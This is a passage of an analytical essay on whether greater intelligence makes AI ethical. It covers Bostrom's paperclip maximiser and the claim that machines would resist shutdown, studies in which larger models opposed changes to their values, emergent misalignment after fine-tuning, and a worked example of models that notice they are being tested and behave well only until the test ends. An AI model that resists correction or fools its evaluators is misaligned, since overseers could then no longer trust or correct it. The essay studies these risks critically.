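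Even then, he regarded this as a precaution. In Read the Sequences' *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls recommending Friendly AI in 2001 "just to be sure", because he did not know whether a superintelligence could devote itself to something pointless. He changed his mind while working on a science fiction story about a device that forced events towards a particular outcome without thinking. He already knew of two other processes that steer the world towards narrow targets, natural selection and human intelligence. Considering the three together gave him the general idea of an optimisation process, which he later used in arguing against Hanson.

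Once he saw intelligence as skill at steering, he realized that this skill does not determine the destination. He reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone. As far as the design made sense, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In a December 2004 message to the SL4 list, Yudkowsky referred to his earlier mistake about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He had already revised the goal that May in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), proposing that the machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought further. He kept the word "intelligence" but warned that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He described the mistake in full in a series of posts in 2008, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*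 (Yudkowsky, 2008).

Yudkowsky admits that he is unsure of the order of these events, and a change of mind proves nothing by itself. But the 1997 argument has a gap however he noticed it, and Smart's argument has the same one. Both men moved from "the machine will understand ethics better than we do" to "the machine will behave better than we do" without explaining why understanding would be enough.

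### Knowing what is right and wanting it

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave the best-known example of a machine that is highly intelligent but not ethical. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. People would be in the way of this goal, even though the machine would have no hostility toward them.

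Bostrom accepted part of Smart's argument. He thought a superintelligence would do ethics better than people to the extent that ethics depends on reasoning and evidence. People could ask it to estimate what they would have valued after thinking for a very long time. But its designers would choose its original motives, and he advised them to make friendliness its top goal. It would have a reason to keep that goal, just as someone who cares about you doesn't want to become a person who wishes you harm, because that would be bad for you.

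The same reasoning implies that a machine would also keep a bad goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if it came to care about people, so it has a reason to avoid that change, however well it understands moral philosophy. Bostrom noted that people often have no clear top goal, so the argument may not apply to them. It may not apply neatly to current AI either, because engineers train neural networks on examples and do not write a top goal into them. This makes it harder to identify where the danger Bostrom described would arise and where his remedy would apply.

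In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom claimed that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A chess program, for example, searches through millions of positions, scores them and picks the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the same search will find terrible moves just as skilfully.

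He added that very different goals would lead to some of the same intermediate steps. A machine that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases can both do more if they stay switched on and have more money and computing power. A machine therefore wouldn't need a survival instinct or a desire for power to resist people who tried to turn it off.

Some philosophers think the chess program is a misleading example. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Many of them accept Hume's point about deduction, but reply that people recognise the badness of agony directly rather than deducing it from neutral facts, much as they recognise that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. On this view, a machine that reasoned well enough would recognise it too. Chalmers's 2010 article on the singularity discusses a related view, going back to Kant, that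 a fully rational being would also be moral.

Smart's argument also requires that recognising a moral truth makes a mind act on it. Yet many people seem to know that what they are doing is wrong and do it anyway. A moral realist can reply that these people don't fully understand, or that a planner that doesn't respond to moral reasons isn't truly intelligent. But people would still have to deal with such a planner even if it didn't count as intelligent.

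Even if the machine acted on the moral truth, people might not like the result. Suppose the truth is that everyone should create as much happiness as possible, and a computer can produce a thousand happy digital minds with the resources that keep one person alive. A perfectly ethical machine might then conclude that it ought to replace us.

Bostrom's thesis concerns only what is possible. If clever machines with dreadful goals are possible, then Smart was wrong to say in 2003 that AIs "must be" more ethical than people. The foundation's 2004 claim that good AIs are highly likely could still be true if the ways people actually build machines favour good goals.

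### Wolves and dogs

In recent essays, Smart has tried to show that more intelligent machines would be more ethical by default. Smart (2025) argued that engineers could get advanced AI they could trust only by repeating what evolution had done for animals, including the development of emotion, immunity and an ethics that is deeply cooperative as well as competitive. He thought this would require many more discoveries in neuroscience and genetics, so he expected only incremental progress over the next ten years. He argued that when truly self-improving AI did arrive, it would share at least those human values that protect sentience and complexity.

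A year later, Smart (2026) believed it had arrived, citing OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to debug its own training. OpenAI had not first reproduced an animal's emotions or immune system, so by his 2025 reasoning there was less cause to trust the result. But he had a new reason for confidence. He wrote that people are domesticating their machines as they once domesticated animals, and that they retire AIs that are not "sufficiently symbiotic" and can't be fixed. Companies do this out of self-interest, because a rogue AI is of little use to anyone. They also increasingly rely on AIs to audit other AIs for bias, deception and resistance to manipulation. Smart compares this auditing to an immune system.

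This is a better argument than the one from learning ability because it identifies something that could make machines cooperative. But if people have to weed out the uncooperative machines, then intelligence alone does not make machines cooperative.

Selection can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development already meets the three conditions for natural selection: AIs differ, some spread more than others, and new ones resemble the old ones that people chose to build on. Selection usually produces selfish organisms, and generous ones mainly where they help relatives or can expect favours in return. Hendrycks thought neither kinship nor expected favours would give advanced AIs much reason to be generous to people.

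In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that those three conditions for natural selection are too easy to meet. A dairy herd meets them too, but the farmer decides which cows breed. AI engineers change designs deliberately and in large steps, and they borrow ideas from rival companies, so AI lacks the separate family lines found in most animals. Boudry and Friederich think that the more foresight guides a process, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild, and the less reason there is to expect selfishness. Selection can favor either docility or cunning, depending on which gets a model copied.

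Domestication can work fast. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only the tamest of his silver foxes. By the sixth generation, some cubs whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. Belyaev did not select for intelligence, and dogs have smaller brains than wolves of the same size, so tameness in animals does not seem to depend on being clever.

But a tame animal serves its owner, which isn't the same as being good. People have bred dogs to guide the blind and also to fight in pits. If companies and armies select AIs for obedience, those AIs may be only as ethical as the people giving the orders.

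Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Suppose a company tests 100 models, of which 20 are uncooperative, and 5 of those 20 can tell when they're being tested and behave well until the test is over. The company retires the other 15, which reduces the uncooperative share from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. Repeating the test won't lower it further, because all the remaining uncooperative models can fool the test. Belyaev's foxes couldn't fool him this way because they didn't know what he was looking for.

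Using several AIs as auditors helps if they make different mistakes. If each auditor misses one deception in ten and their errors are independent, all three of a group of three will miss only one in a thousand. If all three run on the same underlying model, they may miss the same one in ten. Smart recognises the value of independence, since he advises people to consult at least two competing AIs before any critical decision. He also expects millions of personal AIs, each loyal to its user, to push back when a company's or government's central AI overreaches. But he expects the major AI providers to host many of these personal AIs, which would make them a much weaker check on those providers.

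Boudry and Friederich do not claim that people are safe. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", meaning AIs that reproduce without human supervision and compete with one another to survive. They also set aside Bostrom's point that most goals give a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. They do so because the point doesn't depend on selection, which means that even a carefully bred machine could have those reasons.

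Smart finds reassurance in the history of life. He writes that older networks do not disappear when new ones emerge but reorganise and become more symbiotic. The most recent case before AI is the arrival of human culture. Wild mammals have survived it, which fits Smart's statement that older networks do not disappear, but people and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich.

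### How current models behave

People can now test AI models directly, but the models are poor evidence for whether intelligence itself makes machines more ethical. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their makers then train them to behave well. If they are decent, the writing and training may be the reason.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues looked for values in AI models. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving someone's life, and asked which they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They used the answers to calculate a score for every outcome. More capable models answered more consistently. One test was how often a model's preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest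 models the figure was below 1 per cent.

Preferences can be consistent without being good, and some of these were unpleasant. The scores implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models' answers also showed more opposition to future changes in their values, as Bostrom's argument about goals would predict. But the team retrained a small model to give answers closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly, so these values could be changed.

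Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell questioned this kind of test in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that models' answers shifted with small changes in how the questions were laid out, and that models often gave a neutral answer when allowed to. A forced choice can make a slight preference, or a habit of wording, look like a firm ranking of human lives. A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what it will do with real tools and a task to finish.

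Another experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), bears more directly on whether ability and goals can vary independently. Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, some of them about what it would do with power, while the original model gave none. A little extra training had changed the model's apparent values a great deal without making it much more or less intelligent, which counts against the idea that ability brings good conduct with it. The way the change spread is more encouraging for Smart. Different kinds of bad behaviour seem to be linked in a model that has learned from people, and if different kinds of good behaviour are linked too, training in some of them may produce the others.

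Smart would also need evidence that separates the effect of ability from the effect of training. If the most capable models were the most honest, that might be because the companies that make them can also spend the most on teaching them to behave. Researchers would have to compare models of different ability that had received the same training in good behaviour, or none.

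## Is the long-run outcome fixed, or does it depend on what people do?

Training affects how current AI models behave, but later machines could redesign themselves until nothing remained of what people had taught the early ones. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asked how much people's present choices could influence life after a "Transcension", a point at which technology fundamentally changes the nature of life and mind. He listed three possibilities. There may be many possible end states, and people's choices now may affect which one comes about. Mind and reality may settle into the same end state whatever people do. Or people may join a domain that other minds already occupy, and how they get there may make no real difference to it. Goertzel had no idea how likely each possibility was.

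As Goertzel argued, a Transcension could happen even if technology advanced at a steady or slowing rate, so the problems with the milestone charts don't undermine his question. The date affects only how urgent the question is, since nobody needs to plan today for a change 10,000 years away.

Goertzel thought that if there is only one destination, or if other minds already occupy it, people need only decide whether life after a Transcension would be better than life without one, and then help to bring it about or try to prevent it. It is worth working for one kind of Transcension over another only if there are many possible end states.

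This reasoning ignores how the outcome is reached. Two paths could lead to the same long-run outcome even though one kills everyone now alive and the other kills nobody. Everyone dies eventually, but people still care when and how. And even if newcomers can't change a domain that other minds occupy, those minds could treat the newcomers well or badly.

Research to reduce the risk of human extinction can also be worthwhile when we don't know the odds that the outcome is open. Suppose the chance is one in ten, and that if the outcome is open, a piece of research would cut the risk by one percentage point. Overall, the research then cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save about 8 million lives on average in a population of 8.3 billion. This assumes that the research does no harm, but a project to build safe AI first might set off a race that makes everyone less careful.

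### Happiness, growth and choice

Goertzel based his hope of influencing the far future on attractors. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to reach from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. He thought that some ethical principles, such as compassion, were "universal attractors", which arise in many kinds of complex system. In a small tribe, each member is more likely to survive if the others are alive and healthy, so members benefit from being kind to each other. He found it harder to see how compassion would evolve in a large modern society, but suspected that a society without it would collapse into tribes, where it would evolve again. He claimed this only for moderate compassion, not the compassion of a saint.

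Goertzel expected that as a machine repeatedly rewrote itself, abstract principles would survive and specific rules such as "Don't kill humans" would disappear. He also thought the humane qualities in people that Yudkowsky wanted to preserve were too messy to last. He presented this as an intuition and wanted to test it on simple self-modifying programs. But even if he was right, an abstract principle may last because many different outcomes satisfy it, in which case its survival would protect very little.

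He also admitted that a lust for power was simple and abstract enough to persist. This didn't worry him much, because he thought a machine would have to start with that lust and someone would probably have to program it in. Bostrom argues that most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources, which suggests that machines could instead end up seeking power from many different starting points.

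Goertzel built his own principle, Voluntary Joyous Growth, in three steps. He began with happiness, but maximising happiness alone might produce one endless wave of pleasure with no minds, life or thought as people know them. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He conceded that happiness and growth together were "definitively un-Friendly", because people are far from maximally happy and a machine that followed this principle could painlessly replace them with better minds. He added choice to prevent that.

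Adding choice protects people less than it appears to, because Goertzel didn't make choice absolute. When two beings want incompatible things, his principle favors the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. In the earlier example, a machine can run a thousand minds on the resources that keep one person alive. Suppose each mind is as happy as that person and growing as fast. If the person's happiness and growth count as 1, the machine's plan scores 1,000, and the person's refusal has to be worth more than 999 to outweigh it. If the computers become ten times as efficient, it has to be worth more than 9,999. No fixed weight on choice would protect people for long if machines kept improving.

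Goertzel didn't think anyone could guarantee that people who wanted to go on living as they do now would be able to. The options he saw were lying about this, persuading people that the risk was worth taking, or going ahead against their will, and he chose persuasion. As a fallback in case experiments showed that self-improving AI was too dangerous, he described a "Singularity Steward", a machine somewhat smarter than humans and designed to stay that way, which would watch everyone and stop them from developing dangerous technology. The plan makes sense only if people can affect the long-run outcome. He disliked it, but he thought a stable machine would be much easier to build than one that improved itself safely.

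### Smart's embryo

Smart's evo-devo view falls between Goertzel's open and fixed outcomes. In his 2009 chapter, Smart distinguished evolutionary processes, which are random, creative and divergent, from developmental ones, which are predictable and convergent. Identical twins, for example, grow the same organs in the same order but have different fingerprints. On this view, the arrival of machines more intelligent than people is largely fixed, like the growth of a heart, while the company that builds them and the languages they use are open, like fingerprints.

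Even if this is correct, it is not obvious where people fit in. Human embryos grow webbing between their fingers, and the cells in it die on schedule, though they are as much a part of normal development as heart cells. Humanity could likewise be an essential stage in cosmic development and still die out as part of it.

In his list of developmental trends, Smart wrote that advances in complexity slowed during the first half of the universe's history and accelerated during the last half. This is compatible with development, since embryos also change pace as they grow, but it means that the supposed single process was not accelerating for roughly seven billion years.

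A biologist would ideally tell development from accident by running history again. Richard Lenski has done this on a small scale with bacteria. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and gave them the same food. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start, and this took more than 30,000 generations. Comparing all twelve populations makes it clear which changes were predictable. Someone who had seen only the citrate-eating population might have concluded that *E. coli* was bound to evolve that ability.

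On Earth, eyes evolved many times, and people took up farming independently in several regions. These repeats look like Smart's developmental steps. But as far as anyone knows, complex cells arose only once, and so did a species that builds radios. A step that happened only once might still have been inevitable, because the first species to build an industry may prevent others from doing so.

The Earth's success is also weak evidence of how common such success is. Any technological species would look back on an unbroken path from microbes to machines, however rare such species were. The same survivorship bias applies to Smart's argument about stability.

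The physicist Brandon Carter suggested in 1983 that timing might help show whether intelligence was bound to arise or arose by luck. Suppose that intelligence depends on several steps so unlikely that each would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where they all happen in time, the steps will be spread roughly evenly, and the time left over will on average be the habitable period divided by one more than the number of steps. With four such steps and a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, an average of 1.1 billion years would remain. Complex life on Earth probably has about a billion years left before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot. The dates therefore fit a series of lucky accidents quite well, although they don't rule out development.

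Finding life of independent origin on a second planet would be much better evidence. Even microbes would show that the first step was not a freak event, but they would provide no evidence about the step from animals to computers.

### Turning inward

Smart's boldest attempt to test his view on other planets is the transcension hypothesis, which says that advanced civilisations leave ordinary space instead of spreading through it. Prisco (2002) described an early version to the Extropians in *Practical Cosmology*. It was an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen other civilisations when the galaxy seems to have had plenty of time and room for them. In this version, soon after a civilisation learns to send signals or travel between the stars, it also learns how to go somewhere more attractive, and does so. According to Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI*, the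 hypothesis assumes that life has been emerging at a steady average rate, so there should be many civilisations to account for.

Smart recalls in Centauri Dreams that he first presented the hypothesis at an academic meeting in 2010, during a Royal Society conference on extraterrestrial life. He published a full account in 2012 as *The transcension hypothesis*. STEM compression, his supposed trend towards denser and more efficient computing, would carry every civilisation towards the density of a black hole. The Earth would reach that density if it shrank to a ball less than two centimetres across. Smart thought black holes might be ideal for computing, travelling forward in time, merging with other civilisations and producing new universes.

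He proposed two main tests, both unusually specific for this subject. First, every young civilisation's leaked radio and television signals should stop once it develops non-biological intelligence. Second, astronomers should find an inner ring of the galaxy where planets with signs of life are much rarer than further out, because the older civilisations there have already gone.

Neither result would be easy to interpret. Astronomers haven't detected any alien broadcasts, so they can't watch one stop. A civilisation could also fall silent because it had switched to cables or died out. Life could also be rarer near the centre of the galaxy because stars are more crowded there, which puts planets closer to more exploding stars. A planet-mass black hole orbiting a star would be a more distinctive sign. It would still pull on its star, because compression doesn't reduce a planet's gravity, but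 a pull as weak as the Earth's is extremely hard to detect.

A bigger difficulty is that a single exception could leave traces across the whole galaxy. A civilisation that spread at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Smart answered that civilisations that stay in ordinary space are developmental failures, and that such failures are very rare late in any organism's growth. But if 10,000 civilisations have arisen in the galaxy, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 14,000 to give an even chance of no exceptions. Even in rich countries, about 3 in every 1,000 pregnancies that reach 28 weeks end in a stillbirth. At that rate, about 30 of the 10,000 civilisations would have stayed in ordinary space.

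Smart added an ethical reason for silence. He argued that receiving a message makes civilisations more alike, so mature ones might forbid anyone to send messages or probes in order to preserve diversity. He expected young civilisations to break such a rule briefly, which fits the only case we know, since Zaitsev has already broadcast from Earth. But the rule explains why we detect no one only if every civilisation able to spread signals or probes widely always obeys it.

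A simpler explanation for the empty sky is that there is nobody else. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord accounted for how little is known about the origin of life by using the full range of plausible values for each step from planets to civilisations, rather than a single best guess. They found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. We would expect an empty sky in that case too, so it isn't evidence for transcension in particular.

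### People who welcome a successor

Some writers predict that machines will take over and argue that people should welcome it. Moravec called future robots "mind children". In his 1988 book he compared machines displacing DNA to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were clay crystals, which DNA later displaced. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people should give these descendants every advantage and bow out when no longer able to contribute, though he hoped that taxes on robot companies would pay for a comfortable retirement.

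The comparison with children is appealing because most parents hope their children will outlive and outdo them, and a civilisation of machines could survive on worlds that would kill a person in seconds. Hanson takes the comparison literally in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, defining a descendant as anything that inherits features from something else and can pass them on. He argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and that AIs are descendants because they are inheriting almost all of human culture.

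Hanson defines "descendant" so broadly that the term includes pebbles that a kicked pebble sets rolling. He accepts this and says that the descendants most worth indulging inherit more from us, need our support, do little harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. An AI that drove out people's biological children would do badly on the third criterion. One of his readers objected that people rarely value descendants simply for being descendants, and instead love particular people and care about humanity in general.

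Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its founders included Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos", and an anonymous writer called Bayeslord. They urged people to speed up technology and said they had no special loyalty to biological material as the carrier of intelligence. In support, they cited the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter behaves when energy flows through it. They believed that matter tends to form arrangements that capture and disperse energy, and that civilisations follow this tendency as they grow and become more intelligent.

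The political case for e/acc doesn't depend on its claims about thermodynamics, and it is easier to defend than they are. Economic growth has lifted billions of people out of poverty, and a government or company with the power to decide who may build AI could abuse that power. Many supporters care mostly about these political arguments and say they want people to flourish.

England's best-known result, from 2013, sets a minimum on the heat and disorder that a self-copying system must produce. If copies form at a rate g and spontaneously fall back into their ingredients at a rate δ, each copying must raise total entropy by at least ln(g/δ), in units of Boltzmann's constant. If copies form a million times faster than they fall back, the minimum is about 14 units. The result doesn't imply that the systems producing the most entropy are the most likely to arise.

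If dispersing energy were the goal, people and their machines would hardly matter. In one second, the Sun gives off more energy than people would use in 600,000 years at today's rate of 19 trillion watts. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues against choosing entropy, complexity or intelligence as the thing to maximise. One commenter agreed, adding that people should be very suspicious of their mathematics if it gives the highest value to a uniform cloud of gas.

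Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, wants more than growth. His "worthy successor" would be a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place, according to a *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. In 2025 he gathered researchers and philosophers in a San Francisco mansion to discuss the idea. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed at one of Faggella's events, saying that AI could simply remain a tool, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

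Faggella's idea is easiest to sympathise with when applied to the past. Few people wish that fish had been able to stop evolution to protect themselves. A mind as far beyond people as people are beyond fish might enjoy and understand things that nobody can now imagine, and it would be a loss if it never existed.

People are glad that evolution went past fish because they value friendship, music and understanding. Their gladness doesn't come from the fact that people arrived later, since a planet covered in mould could have arrived later too. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were distinct individuals, and he asks whether they would be conscious and care about art and curiosity. He notes that any machine with a goal would study physics but might never make music.

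Another of Faggella's definitions, quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, is harder to accept. It describes a being that surpasses the whole human race in ability, intelligence, chances of survival and, "subsequently", moral value. The word "subsequently" makes moral value follow from ability, but Bostrom's paperclip machine would be a terrible successor to humanity however capable it was.

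Faggella interviewed Smart for his podcast series on worthy successors. According to the notes for The Trajectory's *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence*, Smart thinks intelligence passes through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital minds. He compares general AI to the emergence of cells or brains, and calls it a metasystem transition, Turchin's term for a new level of control. This view gives little support to Faggella's campaign for a worthy successor, which is unnecessary if the next stage's character is fixed as well as its arrival. If only the arrival is fixed, the successor's worth depends on the part of the process that Smart considers open.

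### Does a trend give anyone a reason?

Each of these views tends to treat the direction of history as a reason to go along with it. Goertzel openly proposed that, all else being equal, ethical principles are better if they are in harmony with the nature of the universe. He thought Friendly AI went against that nature, because the old gives way to the new. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (Stewart, 2019) argues that selection has driven the evolution of life along a trajectory, which humanity can use to guide its own evolution.

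A trend can help people predict what will happen and prepare for it, but it doesn't show that the outcome is good. Every human body weakens with age, for example, and that gives doctors no reason to speed up aging. The gap between "is" and "ought" that undermined Yudkowsky's early argument also undermines the argument that people should promote a trend because it has lasted 13.8 billion years.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he once believed machines would replace people and still thinks advocates of replacement deserve a serious hearing. He accepts that nothing in engineering or science requires people to remain superior to machines. That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks machines can't surpass us, but they could surpass us without replacing us. People still play chess, for example, although programs have been better than any human player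 for about twenty years.

Believing that the outcome is fixed can also help make it so. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected people to lose control permanently to a machine that he hoped would be benevolent. He would have preferred another outcome, but thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. If ten laboratories each believe that the other nine will go ahead regardless, each has a reason to continue even if all ten would rather stop, and the process looks inevitable to outsiders. Unlike the formation of stars, though, this process might end if the laboratories agreed to stop and could each check that the others had.

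### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think the real continuity lies in a set of ideologies. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, they grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Several people in the early singularity community belong to more than one of these movements. Goertzel, for instance, has worked on general AI and written a cosmist manifesto.

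Gebru and Torres traced the bundle to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argued that the same wish to produce superior beings now drives the race for general AI, and that talk of utopia and extinction distracts from harm to workers, artists and the environment. They also argued that nobody can test a general AI properly, because nobody can specify everything it is for. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry. Gebru and Torres wanted researchers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes.

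James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already objected to the label in 2023, when Gebru and Torres were using it online. They thought it lumped together people with very different politics, including left-wing transhumanists, and resembled a conspiracy theory. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the movements disagree about too much to be a single ideology. The quarrels between Hanson, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil support Brennan's argument. The label covers people who want to stop the development of superintelligence as well as people who want to speed it up.

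An idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which critics of eugenics use too. The objection about testing doesn't depend on the history, and it has some force because general-purpose models keep behaving in unexpected ways.

The comparison with eugenics is fairest where someone ranks beings by ability and uses the ranking to decide who gets the future. Faggella does this with the word "subsequently". Goertzel's rule for settling conflicts comes close, because it favours whoever can produce more happiness and growth. The comparison fits Yudkowsky's Friendly AI much less well, since he wanted to preserve what people value, however clever the machines became.

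Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term "successionism" obscures how widespread the wish for posthumans is. Many people who reject replacement by machines still want to merge with them or upload their minds, and would be happy for transformed humans to replace the biological species. In October 2026, Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took this as a call for replacement.

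A transhumanist can fairly answer that choosing to change is very different from dying out, as long as people can refuse. But refusing may become difficult. Nobody has to own a smartphone, yet people without one increasingly struggle to use a bank or park a car. If most people merged with machines and the economy adapted to them, those who stayed biological might still have the right to refuse but no practical way to exercise it.
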